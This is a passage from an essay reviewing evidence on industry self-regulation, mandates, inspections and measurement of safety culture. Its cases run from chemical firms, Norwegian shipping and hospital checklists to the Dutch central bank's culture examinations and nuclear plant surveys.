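Members initially polluted more than comparable firms and then reduced their emissions more slowly. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Its progress sped up after 1990 because of non-members, while members improved no faster than they had before the programme existed.

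The finding that members improved more slowly is less certain. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That test was limited because most members had joined at the start and stayed, so few firms could be observed both inside and outside the programme. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make their improvement look slower. The study does support the conclusion that membership brought no visible improvement in emissions, despite the programme's 100 practices.

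King and Lenox suggest that the companies were protecting their shared reputation, which an association can do by changing what the public thinks. Later work fits this explanation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical firm did less harm to the others after the industry formed a new institution. King also reports, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that Responsible Care raised chemical companies' share prices by reducing public concern. Members have reason to keep a programme with these benefits even if it changes nothing in the plants, much as Meyer and Rowan would expect.

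For accidents, though, the evidence favours the programme. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. Firms that join may differ from firms that don't, so they used regulators' pressure on firms over pollution, which made firms more likely to join but, they assumed, had no direct effect on accidents. That assumption is open to doubt, since a firm in trouble over pollution may replace leaking pipes, which would also prevent accidents. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

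Even the smaller figure is a reason not to dismiss Responsible Care as show. Companies may have acted on accidents and neglected emissions because an explosion wrecks their own equipment and makes the news, while a steady legal discharge costs them little. If so, the programme helped companies do what they already had reason to do, whereas a regulator usually also wants changes that companies have little reason to make on their own.

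The industry later added outside verification and a way of disciplining members, which King credits partly to the criticism in the study. The results have been modest. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, followed 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010. They compared the change in accidents at members' plants after certification became compulsory in 2005 with the change at other plants, and found no significant effect. Accidents are uncommon, so the study could have missed a small benefit. Preliminary results from Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) were a little better, with members' emissions falling relative to those of other plants, although the rate of decline didn't change. Together, these studies give little support to the idea that outside auditing alone will make a programme that exists only on paper change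 how plants work.

### Promises under surveillance

A private certifier can't fine anyone, so the trade association's experience may not carry over to a government. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some of the plants had committed to policing their own compliance. Such a commitment can take little effort and still benefit a firm. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, reduces penalties for firms that find, report and correct their own violations. Short and Toffel asked which plants then complied better.

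Plants were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators closely monitored both them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitments without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to follow through.

Firms mind being watched mainly because of what may follow, so it seems odd that surveillance helps and threats do not. One explanation is that a firm that makes a promise to escape a penalty gets what it wants once the regulator accepts the promise, whereas a firm that expects inspectors every year has to keep performing. Selection could also produce this pattern, since regulators presumably threaten the firms they already suspect, and firms that volunteer may have been better run all along. A threat does not always spoil the result, either. Eastern, the American university, designed its safety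 system while facing a fine and made it work.

The finding about poor compliers is more discouraging, because they are the firms a regulator most wants to change. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace enforcement based on deterrence. Their study also gives regulators a reason to inspect competitors together. A manager can more easily defend spending money to keep a promise if rivals can't save money by breaking theirs.

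### Safer decks, more groundings

Emissions data can show whether a programme worked, but not how it affected people's daily work. The best evidence on daily work comes from Norwegian coastal shipping. The International Safety Management Code, compulsory since 1998, requires shipowners to run a safety management system. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations' shipping agency, drew up the code after disasters in which managers' errors played an important part, such as the capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* in 1987. A shipowners' federation described the aim in a leaflet as a move from a culture of "unthinking" compliance to one of "thinking" self-regulation.

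*One size fits all?* tries to explain why injuries on Norwegian passenger ships fell under these rules while accidents to the ships increased. Kristine Størkersen, Stian Antonsen and Trond Kongsvik interviewed 19 officials at two government agencies, and 12 office staff and 16 crew members at companies that run high-speed passenger boats. *Bureaucracy overload calling for audit implosion* (Størkersen, 2018) drew on 83 interviews and found that injuries also fell on cargo vessels while ship accidents increased.

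Injuries and ship accidents have little in common. Passenger ships in Norwegian waters reported 2,704 injuries and 938 ship accidents between 2000 and 2014, and only 15 of the injuries happened on the bridge during navigation. People got hurt while mooring, loading, cooking or doing maintenance. Ships ran aground or hit quays, and investigators mostly found that a technical fault or an inattentive or sleeping navigator had disrupted the navigation first.

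Written procedures suit routine work. A crew that ties up at the same quay every day can think through the risks in advance and put on protective equipment, and it can usually spare the extra minute. Crew members approved of the procedures for maintenance, rest periods and emergency drills, which matched their own idea of good seamanship. One, with 17 years in the job, remembered having no emergency training at the start.

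The procedures for the bridge were sensible too. Navigators had to give the sailing their full attention, stay off the phone unless the water was clear, and keep out anyone who didn't need to be there. One navigator, leafing through the manual during an interview, said it was ironic that he agreed with these rules but couldn't follow them. Customers, the office and the next crew kept ringing. Navigators also had to find replacements for sick colleagues, answer emails and fill in logs and safety documents. They did much of this while steering because doing it after the watch would have cut into their sleep. The safety system required navigators to concentrate but also added to the paperwork that distracted them.

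Another crew member on the bridge would have helped, but the companies said they couldn't afford one. Norwegian counties award passenger routes to the cheapest bidder that meets their criteria, and most also impose fines when boats run late. Managers admitted that a company planning to spend more on safety than the law required would lose the contract. So the companies wrote new procedures, which cost almost nothing, instead of paying for an extra sailor.

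Størkersen blames the audits for much of the excess paper. The Code is short and leaves the details to shipowners. Auditors check that a system covers the required topics and that the crew uses it, but they don't judge the quality of its contents. Many companies therefore bought standardised systems that were easy to audit but far too complicated for a small coastal vessel. Shipowners can also choose which private organisation certifies them, and are known to prefer one that is lenient about their weak points. Edelman's judges had likewise checked that a grievance procedure existed without asking whether it worked. One Norwegian official could not explain why ships with functioning systems and good audit results kept colliding with quays.

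Symbolic compliance only partly describes what happened on the bridge. In Meyer and Rowan's theory, organisations keep paperwork separate from the work, so an empty programme wastes money but does no other harm. On the bridge, paperwork replaced some of the work. A regulator who orders another safety document on the assumption that it can't hurt may therefore be wrong.

The interviews make this account plausible, but the accident figures don't prove it. The figures begin in 2000, after the Code had come into force, so they can't show what changed when it took effect. They also cover all passenger vessels, while the company interviews came only from high-speed boats. The researchers hadn't asked anyone to compare injuries with ship accidents, and drew the connection themselves afterwards. Automation, smaller crews and changes in reporting may also have contributed, though the researchers thought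 the trends differed too much for these to explain everything.

### What the crews learned from the binders

Some evidence from these boats supports the view that structure changes culture. Some crew members said that the binders of procedures had made them think more systematically about safety and see the consequences of their actions. Ashore, safety managers used the Code to defend their budgets. One had just had to explain to an operations manager why safety work needed any money. The Code gave safety staff an argument that their colleagues couldn't easily dismiss, which is a small version of what Hopkins wanted.

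Other crew members had become cynical. Navigators thought that much of the documentation existed to let managers "cover their backs", and one complained that the crew was there for the office when it should have been the other way round. Another laughed that with so much talk of safety, people stopped caring about it. Schein's account of how solutions become assumptions fits both reactions. Emergency drills solve the problem of what to do in a fire, but crews that spend most of their time completing forms for the next audit will learn mainly how to satisfy auditors.

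Structure can therefore change a culture for the worse, and the outcome depends a good deal on whether people have the time and staff to follow the procedure. An inspector could check this by asking a navigator how many phone calls came in on the last crossing and who wrote up the log. Some of the Norwegian officials were already using audits to point out unnecessary parts of a company's system that it should drop. They could not put a second person on the bridge, but the counties could, by writing crew numbers into their tenders. Every bidder would then face the same cost, and none would lose the contract by being careful.

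Regulators also need a measure of results that doesn't come from the programme. King and Lenox could look beyond the chemical companies' self-assessments only because the law made American factories report their emissions, and they thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. Without such figures, a regulator has to watch people work or rely on the firm's own account.

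## Whether mandates and inspections work as well as willing adoption

Hospitals routinely record deaths, so researchers can test a safety programme without relying on anyone's account of it. Several health systems have adopted the same practice, some because their staff wanted it and others because a government did. Comparing them should show how much willingness matters, though they differ in other ways too.

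### A checklist for surgeons

A surgical team using the World Health Organization's 19-item checklist stops three times: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the room. They confirm aloud who the patient is and which operation is planned, check that the patient has had any antibiotics they need, and count the sponges. They also introduce themselves by name and role, and the surgeon describes what might go wrong. These last two steps are partly an attempt to change culture, since a nurse who has already spoken may find it easier to speak up later.

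*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a study of the checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries, which followed 3,733 patients before its introduction and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with a major complication fell from 11% to 7%. The hospitals took part willingly, and each needed its administration's support and a local researcher to lead the project.

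Hospitals in Ontario had less choice about using surgical checklists, because the province's health ministry announced that from July 2010 it would publish how often each hospital used one. Hospitals were required only to report use, but none would have wanted to report zero, and more than a third of those studied started using a checklist in April 2010 alone. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals before and after checklists were introduced. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change small enough to be due to chance, and complications barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%.

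One explanation is that many teams in Ontario ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. An operating-room nurse often decided whether a team had completed it, and had little to gain by recording that colleagues had not. Lucian Leape, a patient safety expert at Harvard, doubted such figures in an editorial reported in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the compulsory checklist in only 39% of operations.

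Ontario's follow-up was also short. Urbach and colleagues counted deaths from the fourth to the sixth month after each hospital began using the checklist, and teams may need longer than that to get used to speaking up. But Haynes and colleagues found a large fall even though they started counting in the first week, and longer follow-up periods in Ontario gave similar results.

Urbach and colleagues found that hospitals that adopted the checklist early did no better than those that waited for the deadline. This counts somewhat against the idea that the checklist worked less well because reluctant hospitals were compelled to use it. But the date of adoption is a crude sign of enthusiasm, and some early adopters may only have been preparing for the ministry's deadline.

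The two studies' results are also closer than their headline figures suggest. Haynes and colleagues found that deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6% in the four hospitals in rich countries, one of which was in Toronto, but this fall could be due to chance. Only the hospitals in poorer countries had a clear fall, from 2.1% to 1.0%. Ontario's results are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so they rule out a halving of the odds but not a smaller, useful benefit.

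Some of the original improvement may not have come from the checks. One of the eight hospitals was already carrying out all six tracked safety steps for 94% of its patients. That figure didn't change, yet the hospital's complication rate fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better teamwork or chance could explain this. So could the Hawthorne effect, the tendency of people to perform better when they know they are being studied. Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the room made no difference to the results, but staff may have taken more care throughout the study because they knew about it.

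South Carolina is the usual example of willing adoption. Harvard's *South Carolina hospitals see major drop in post-surgical deaths* describes a voluntary twelve-step programme offered to every hospital in the state. Hospitals adapted a surgical checklist to their own needs, tried it on a small scale, and had people observe and coach the teams using it. Berry, Edmondson and colleagues, in *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*, add that each hospital formed a leadership team of clinicians and executives. At the fourteen hospitals that finished the programme, the death rate within 30 days of surgery fell from 3.38% in 2010 to 2.84% in 2013, while at the state's other 44 hospitals it went from 3.5% to 3.71%.

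The 14 hospitals selected themselves, first by joining and then by finishing. Any hospital that joined and gave up counted among the other 44. A hospital that can complete twelve steps is probably well run in other ways, and its managers may have been making other improvements too. The two groups had similar death rates and trends beforehand, which makes the comparison more convincing but doesn't remove this problem. Alex Haynes, one of the researchers, acknowledged in HeraldNet's *Simple checklists for surgery save lives, a new study finds* that differences between the hospitals might account for the result. More than a quarter of the gap that opened between the groups came from the rise in death rates at the other hospitals.

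Even if the programme caused the whole difference, willingness may not have been what mattered, because South Carolina's hospitals also had coaching. Nearly all of Ontario's hospitals ran some training or education when they introduced the checklist, but the province didn't require formal team training or standardise how hospitals went about it. A ministry could require coaching. The most useful comparison for a regulator would be between hospitals that had to accept good coaching and hospitals that volunteered for it, but nobody has made that comparison.

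Scotland is better evidence than South Carolina of what a government can do. It introduced the checklist in every acute hospital as part of a national safety programme, so hospitals couldn't choose whether to take part. According to *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (2024), a study of the programme found a 36.6% relative fall in deaths among surgical patients, with no similar improvement among other patients. This shows that surgical deaths can fall sharply when a checklist is introduced centrally, though other parts of the programme may have contributed, and the figures don't measure whether surgeons felt that the checklist was theirs.

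Reviews of the wider research also find uneven results. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* (2016) covers 25 studies and finds that checklists did not consistently reduce adverse events after surgery. *Mortality trends after voluntary checklist based surgical safety collaborative*, a summary on the US government patient safety site PSNet, notes that checklists reduced deaths and complications in randomised trials but had mixed results in ordinary use. The most likely explanation is that the checklist works when a team actually carries it out, and that an order alone is often not enough to make a team do so.

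### Infections in intensive care

*Why didn't checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?*, from The Incidental Economist, reports that Ontario's ministry adopted checklists after noticing an earlier success in Michigan. Doctors in intensive care often put a tube called a central line into a large vein, and bacteria that enter with it can cause a dangerous bloodstream infection. Peter Pronovost and colleagues asked Michigan's intensive care units to follow five practices: washing their hands, cleaning the patient's skin with chlorhexidine, using full sterile drapes and clothing, preferring a vein under the collarbone, and removing lines patients no longer needed. Within 18 months, the average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of central line use.

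*Optimising the community-based approach to healthcare improvement* reports that 103 Michigan units, with 85% of the state's intensive care beds, volunteered after a statewide invitation and completed the programme. The state hospital association hosted it, and teams could choose the order of the steps and adapt some of the materials. They met twice a year and talked regularly by phone, so a unit with a high infection rate could see that others had brought theirs down. The organisers relied mainly on persuasion, though they sometimes threatened sanctions against units that fell behind.

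In 2009 the National Patient Safety Agency, an English government body, set out to repeat this success with a programme called Matching Michigan. Nearly all of England's units, more than 200, took part. They joined in four successive groups, so researchers could compare units in the programme with units still waiting. By the end the infection rate in adult units had fallen by about 60% to 1.48, almost exactly Michigan's figure.

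But infections were falling just as fast in the units that hadn't started the programme. Each new group began at about the infection rate the previous group had already reached. Infections that patients caught outside intensive care, which the programme didn't target, fell equally fast. The programme's evaluation, *Matching Michigan*, concluded that the improvement was probably part of a wider trend across the health service.

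Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013), in *Explaining Matching Michigan*, investigated why the programme had added so little. They spent about 910 hours observing 19 intensive care units, 17 of which were taking part, and interviewed 98 staff. In 11 of the 17, staff thought the programme had made little difference to what they did. Staff in five units said it had strengthened improvements they had already begun, and those in only one said it had transformed their care.

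Many staff saw the programme as one more order from the government, although its organisers presented it as cooperative and had put a senior intensive care doctor and a senior nurse in charge. One consultant (a senior hospital doctor) said it had been "dumped on top of us from above". Some suspected that the agency would use their infection figures to shame them. Hospital executives sometimes made things worse by emailing units to demand missing data, which encouraged box-ticking.

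They also had reason to think the problem was already solved. The health department had been promoting almost the same practices since 2007, and one consultant saw nothing new in the programme except a recommendation to wear a hat. In another unit, someone crossed out the title on the programme's file and wrote "Exceeding Michigan". England's first group of units did start with an infection rate of 3.7, less than half of Michigan's.

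This history makes the English case weaker evidence against mandates than it first appears. Since 2001 the government had made hospitals report certain infections, given inspectors new powers and, in some places, tied part of a hospital's income to compliance. Staff described these measures as harsh and coercive, but they had largely adopted the practices the government demanded. Dixon-Woods and colleagues saw consistently good handwashing and routine use of chlorhexidine, and the recommended practices were widely used even in the two units outside the programme. The government's campaign may therefore have produced much of the improvement that left Matching Michigan little room to reduce infections further. It can't explain all of the improvement, because long-term data show these infection rates falling steeply from 1990, well before the campaign began.

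Hierarchy had been harder to change than hygiene, and a rule on gowns and drapes doesn't give a junior doctor the confidence to contradict a consultant. One junior doctor admitted to putting in central lines wearing gloves but no other protective clothing, because the consultant in charge did it that way and would make the rest of the day miserable for anyone who objected.

Staff at the transformed unit had assumed they had no particular problem until they collected their own figures and found a high infection rate. A determined young consultant then built a team of doctors and nurses. When someone put in a line, a senior nurse watched and was allowed to interrupt. The consultants arranged to be observed too, so that juniors could see the rules applied to everyone. The unit's reported infection rate fell to zero. Its staff described the programme as the first that belonged to them, although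 it came from the same government agency that other units resented.

In the five units where the programme helped, local leaders used its official status to ask for money and to tell reluctant colleagues that good practice was now compulsory. A nurse elsewhere called the programme "merely a hook" for changes that staff already wanted to make. Safety managers at Norwegian shipping companies similarly used an international code to defend their budgets. If an organisation already has willing people, a requirement from outside can strengthen their position.

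The evidence has several weaknesses. Dixon-Woods and colleagues visited each unit only for a limited period, so they may have missed later changes, and they didn't measure compliance systematically. One of the four researchers, Julian Bion, was also the programme's senior clinical lead. Units waiting to join knew what was coming and may have started early, which would hide some of the programme's effect. The infection rates are also uncertain, because units that look harder for infections find more, and *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* (2025) points out that units differed substantially in how they detected and reported them.

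The contrast between the two programmes also can't show how much willingness matters. Michigan had no comparison group, so some of its fall may also have been part of a wider trend. Dixon-Woods and colleagues cite a later randomised trial in other hospitals, where the Michigan programme outperformed the trend, so it probably works in favourable conditions. But England's version differed from Michigan's in several ways at once. Its units attended only two training events, and few joined the online meetings afterwards, so most never found out how their practice compared with other units'.

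### Inspectors who come at random

The hospital studies are all hard to interpret because organisations that adopt a practice willingly tend to differ from those that don't. Inspectors in California randomly chose some of the workplaces they visited, which avoids this problem. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that had been eligible for a visit but weren't chosen.

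In testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Levine (2012) reported that inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury compensation costs than uninspected ones. The researchers found no effect on jobs, wages, sales, credit ratings or firms' chances of survival, though a study of this size could miss small effects.

This is the strongest evidence so far that outside pressure works on firms that didn't ask for it. Workplaces were chosen for inspection at random, so the average includes managers who resented the visit as well as those who welcomed it. Some of the fall in injuries might reflect under-reporting, since a recent inspection gives employers a reason to discourage claims. But minor injuries are the easiest to hide, and they cost little. If under-reporting were the main explanation, the number of injuries should have fallen by a larger percentage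 than their cost, but the cost fell more.

The trial compared inspected and uninspected workplaces that were all subject to the same rules. It therefore shows that enforcing a rule prevents more injuries than the rule alone, but it didn't test whether rules work better than persuasion. It also can't show how the inspections prevented injuries, or whether staff became more willing to report hazards. Fewer injuries don't guarantee fewer disasters, as the record of Norway's passenger ships showed.

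### Whether a penalty can weaken a motive

Critics of enforcement worry that people who once did the right thing out of conscience will start to treat it as a matter of cost. The most famous evidence comes from day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind if parents had not collected their children by four in the afternoon. For *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) recorded late arrivals at ten centres for 20 weeks in 1998. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random began fining parents ten shekels (about $2.70) for arriving at least ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing.

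At the six centres that introduced a fine, late arrivals rose from an average of about 8 a week per centre before the fine to about 16 while it was in force. Lateness did not go back down when the centres dropped the fine at the start of the seventeenth week, and it averaged nearly 19 in the last four weeks. At the four centres without a fine, it fell from 10 to about 8.

The popular explanation is that the fine turned the teacher's extra time into a service that parents could buy without guilt. Gneezy and Rustichini also proposed another, based on what the parents knew. The contract didn't say what would happen to someone who was often late, so a cautious parent might have feared something serious, such as losing the child's place. Once the fine was introduced, parents could infer that ten shekels was the worst that could happen. Both explanations fit the fact that parents kept arriving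 late after the fine ended, since removing it would not necessarily restore their guilt or fear.

How a regulator should respond depends on why the fine had its effect. If it showed people how mild the consequences were, the regulator can make clear that worse penalties may follow, as Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid of penalties is meant to do. If it removed their guilt, the threat of worse penalties might still make them obey, but they would do so out of calculation and have less reason to report a problem that no inspector could find.

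The fine that backfired in Gneezy and Rustichini's study was less than the price of an hour's babysitting, and they thought a large enough fine would stop anyone coming late. The study was also small, covering ten centres in one part of Haifa. A French city that fined late parents got the opposite result. It had involved parents in planning the scheme and explained the trouble that lateness caused for staff. Its fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and persistent offenders could lose their child's place. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2019) chose the Haifa study for replication because it contradicts a basic assumption about penalties.

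*Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation* (Tenbrunsel and Messick, 1999) reports three laboratory studies of dilemmas in which each person gains by not cooperating but everyone loses if nobody cooperates. In two of the studies, people cooperated less when there was a weak system of surveillance and sanctions than when there was none. The second study suggested that this happened because the prospect of a sanction led people to see the choice as a business decision instead of an ethical one.

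Later experiments suggest that this effect isn't fixed. Rees, Tenbrunsel and Diekmann (2022), in *It's Just Business*, found that thinking in business terms affected how far people misrepresented the facts. People who saw a decision as ethical differed from those who saw it as business in how much they weighed costs against benefits and cared about others. Changing these ways of thinking made misrepresentation more or less common. A regulator who explains whom a rule protects, as the French city did, may therefore lose less goodwill than one who only announces the penalty for breaking it.

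None of these experiments put a regulator in charge of a firm. They tested individuals deciding for themselves, whereas a company's directors may already treat safety rules as a matter of cost, in which case a fine has little sense of duty to weaken. Engineers and technicians who take pride in careful work have the most such motivation to lose, but they don't usually pay the regulator's fine. The danger is that managers will penalise them in turn. If a firm that has been fined for missing reports starts docking ten dollars from a technician's pay for each one, the technician is in the same position as the parents fined at the day-care centre.

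The results of the experiments and the California trial can both be correct. Small, isolated penalties may do more harm than good, while inspections by an agency with real powers reduced injuries on average. Regulators therefore have reason to avoid token fines, which may weaken people's own motives without deterring anyone.

### What nobody counted

Few of these researchers tried to measure culture, and people's assumptions are harder to count than deaths, infections, injuries or late arrivals. Haynes and colleagues expected the checklist to work partly by changing culture, but they couldn't measure how reliably teams held the introductions and briefings meant to change it. Urbach and colleagues accepted that checklists might improve teamwork and make safety a higher priority, but reported only that any such gains hadn't led to meaningful improvements in patients' outcomes. Matching Michigan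 supplied a staff survey to get units talking about safety, but only three of the 17 units that Dixon-Woods and colleagues studied handed it out.

The studies therefore support, with some confidence, the claim that outside pressure can change what people do, even when they would rather be left alone. They offer little evidence about culture beyond the one English unit that transformed itself, where willingness came after the programme arrived. The infection figures shocked people who had thought they were doing well, and a consultant they respected then followed the same rules as everyone else. A regulator can require such figures, but it cannot ensure that a unit has a consultant like that.

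## Whether a regulator can measure culture

A regulator can't penalise a firm for a bad culture or reward it for a good one unless it can tell which the firm has. An inspector who finds a leaking valve can compare it with a written standard. In *Nudge, Push, Force*, which advises inspectors of sites where major accidents could happen, Hailwood points out that they have no such external measure for safety culture. Regulators have therefore borrowed methods from psychology and management research.

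### Ways of finding out

Surveys are the cheapest way to hear from many people. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) compares a 2010 survey of staff at 63 American nuclear sites, 97% of those operating, with the plants' records. Staff marked on a seven-point scale how far they agreed with 110 statements, including one about feeling safe to tell a supervisor about their own mistakes. The researchers kept 60 of the statements and grouped them under nine headings, including management's commitment to safety, willingness to raise concerns and the quality of training.

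Nearly everyone surveyed strongly agreed that they were personally responsible for safety. Those statements averaged 6.54 out of 7, and the answers had little connection with how well a plant performed. The researchers learned far more from statements about management's commitment, which averaged 5.07. A survey that asks people about their own attitudes may mostly record good intentions.

Interviews take longer than questionnaires, but an interviewer can ask what somebody means. *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture*, from the Dutch central bank (De Nederlandsche Bank), describes how the bank's examiners noticed that members of one board kept using the word "respect". The examiners asked each member about it and concluded that the members were still too polite to criticise one another plainly. A questionnaire might well have recorded only that the board was respectful.

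An observer at a meeting relies less on what people say about themselves and can note who speaks, whom the chair ignores and whether anyone questions a proposal. But people who know that a regulator is watching may behave better than usual, and one meeting is a small sample.

A regulator can also make a firm assess itself, as Canada's does with nuclear operators. GRIP's *How bank supervisors can better address behavior and culture* notes that Australia's prudential regulator, which oversees the soundness of financial firms, has required self-assessments too. This saves the regulator work and makes managers examine their own firm, but they may miss its problems. For *Moving from reflex to reflection* (2023), the Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank, reviewed its examinations of 19 banks and judged that about half had an optimistic view of their own risk culture. At those banks, it found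 even more often that people had little room to challenge decisions. If that pattern is general, self-assessments will be least reliable at the firms that most need them.

### An examination by the Dutch central bank

The 2008 financial crisis convinced De Nederlandsche Bank that it couldn't judge a bank from its figures alone. It began supervising behaviour and culture in 2010, with a team that included organisational psychologists. By 2015 it had carried out more than 50 assessments of banks, insurers, pension funds and trust offices. FINSIA, an Australasian finance body, later reported that a team of 13 experts had carried out a total of 100 assessments.

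The central bank chooses firms according to risk. Sometimes it identifies a firm through its analysis of the whole sector, for example because the board has changed a great deal. In other cases the firm's regular supervisors ask for help. One medium-sized institution kept breaking rules even after a fine and a reorganisation of its risk management. Its supervisors said they couldn't grasp something about the way people there behaved.

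The examiners first read about the firm's business, governance and problems. They settle on a question, such as whether the management board or the supervisory board that oversees it is really in charge. They also pick one important decision to trace, perhaps a merger or a new product, because people find it easier to describe a particular event than their culture. Then they meet the management board in person and admit that it is awkward to ask for openness in an examination the board can't refuse.

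Next, board members fill in a questionnaire about themselves and how the board works. Some have sent a CV instead, or a letter saying that they didn't understand the questions, but the central bank generally insists that they complete it. The examiners study the minutes and interview members of both boards and some staff about the chosen decision. They may survey employees at every level. Towards the end, two examiners usually sit in on a board meeting to check their impressions. Alex Wynaendts, then chief executive of the insurer Aegon, told a Dutch magazine that the meeting felt normal within a few minutes.

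Each examiner sorts the evidence alone before the team compares notes. The team accepts a pattern only if evidence from several methods supports it. Supervisors who took no part in the examination then question the findings, both before and after the team reaches its verdict of red, orange or green.

The examiners prefer to deliver their findings in what they call a "challenging dialogue" with the board, because they think people rarely change their behaviour after reading a report. They might say that three directors had doubts about the merger but kept quiet once the chief executive had spoken, and ask the board why. If the verdict is green, the central bank encourages the board. If it is orange, the central bank explains what it expects and presses the board to deal with the risks. If it is red, the central bank demands quick changes and takes formal action if necessary. It then follows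 up, and in a number of cases board members have lost their jobs.

The Dutch central bank looks for patterns it considers dangerous in any firm, such as groupthink or a chief executive whom nobody contradicts. It has no model culture that it wants every firm to copy. *Can Soft Regulation Prevent Financial Crises?* (Conley, Williams and colleagues, 2019) quotes a consultant who noted that no article of Dutch law forbids a dominant chief executive. The central bank can only explain why it thinks one is dangerous and put pressure on the firm.

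According to the central bank, more than half of the boards examined by 2015 had serious problems with their culture. But it had picked many of these firms because it was already worried about them, so the figure is weak evidence about Dutch boards in general. The examiners checked one another's work carefully, but that doesn't show their verdicts were right. Testing the verdicts would require finding out whether firms with red ones later got into more trouble than firms with green ones, which would be difficult because a red verdict is meant to make the firm change.

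Conley and colleagues interviewed 25 people, including central bank staff, executives of supervised firms and outside advisers. They found that the programme was generally well received but that its tangible effect "remains unproven". They also asked whether the examiners see real behaviour or a performance, and suspected that the good reception might depend on Dutch business culture. In its 2023 review, the central bank reported that most of the 19 banks had worked to improve how they made decisions. This is encouraging, but the central bank was judging banks it had been pressing to change, and it had no comparison group.

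Some bankers objected that the examiners looked mainly at the people at the top. One called management's influence on culture "totally overrated". Focusing on the top makes sense for a bank, where a few directors can approve a merger that ruins it. It would suit a chemical plant less well, because workers on the night shift can hide their mistakes even when the board debates freely.

### Whether scores go with safety

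Surveys are easier to test than the judgement of a team of psychologists, because researchers can compare scores with outcomes. Morrow and colleagues, two of whom worked for the NRC and one for INPO, compared each nuclear site's average score with 11 measures of its performance in the same year and the year after.

Plants with better scores generally had fewer problems. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and −1 means a perfect straight-line relationship in which problems fall as scores rise. For the overall score, 13 of the 22 correlations were statistically significant, compared with about one expected by chance. The significant correlations ranged from −0.26 to −0.45, and even the strongest leaves about four-fifths of the variation between plants unexplained. The correlation with unplanned emergency shutdowns was −0.37 in the same year and −0.27 in the next.

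Some of these measures overlap with the survey. One counts concerns taken to the NRC, and staff who say in a survey that their managers ignore problems are presumably more likely to go to the regulator. Others depend on inspectors' opinions about why something went wrong. Emergency shutdowns and chemical impurities in the plant's systems are better evidence because they don't depend on anyone's view of the culture, and both were associated with low survey scores in each year.

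The overall score had no significant correlation with the rate of industrial accidents in either year. This fits the record of Norway's passenger ships, where injuries and vessel accidents moved in opposite directions. Morrow and colleagues also warn that a single survey can't show causation, and that nobody has established a score above which a culture counts as healthy. A regulator therefore has no sound basis for setting a pass mark.

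### Injuries that come before the survey

Miller, Hammond and colleagues (2019) are more hopeful about this research and suggest that culture evaluations may serve as a leading indicator, meaning one that changes before safety does. That depends on whether a poor climate comes before the injuries or after them. Many researchers had surveyed staff, compared the answers with injuries from previous months or years, and treated the result as evidence that a poor climate causes injuries. But injuries may also worsen the climate, because a worker who has just seen a colleague break an arm may think less of the company's safety procedures.

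Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, pooled earlier studies and separated injuries that came before the climate measurement from those that came after. Past injuries predicted a group's safety climate with a correlation of −0.29, and climate predicted later injuries with a correlation of −0.24. The researchers call the difference "very small", and an earlier review by Clarke had found that climate predicted later injuries more strongly than past injuries predicted climate. The two estimates rest on only 10 and 11 sets of results. The safest reading is that injuries and climate affect each other about equally.

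Even so, this makes surveys less useful as warnings. Suppose two plants run equally dangerous operations, and one had a serious accident last month. Its staff will probably give it a lower score, but the regulator already knows about the accident. A warning would be most useful at the other plant, which will score well because it has been lucky so far. To show that surveys add information beyond injury records, researchers would need to compare plants with similar records and see whether the lower-scoring ones had more injuries afterwards.

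Better survey questions can reduce the problem. Beus and colleagues found that many surveys ask how risky the job is, and that the answers correlate closely with past injuries but describe the work more than the climate. Perceived management commitment was the most reliable predictor of later injuries, with a correlation of −0.30, and it predicted later injuries better than past injuries predicted perceived commitment. A regulator that can ask only a few questions should ask what managers do when safety costs money.

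Climate scores also predicted injuries less well as the period after the survey grew longer, and the studies followed workplaces for only about nine months on average. A score from four years ago is therefore probably of little use.

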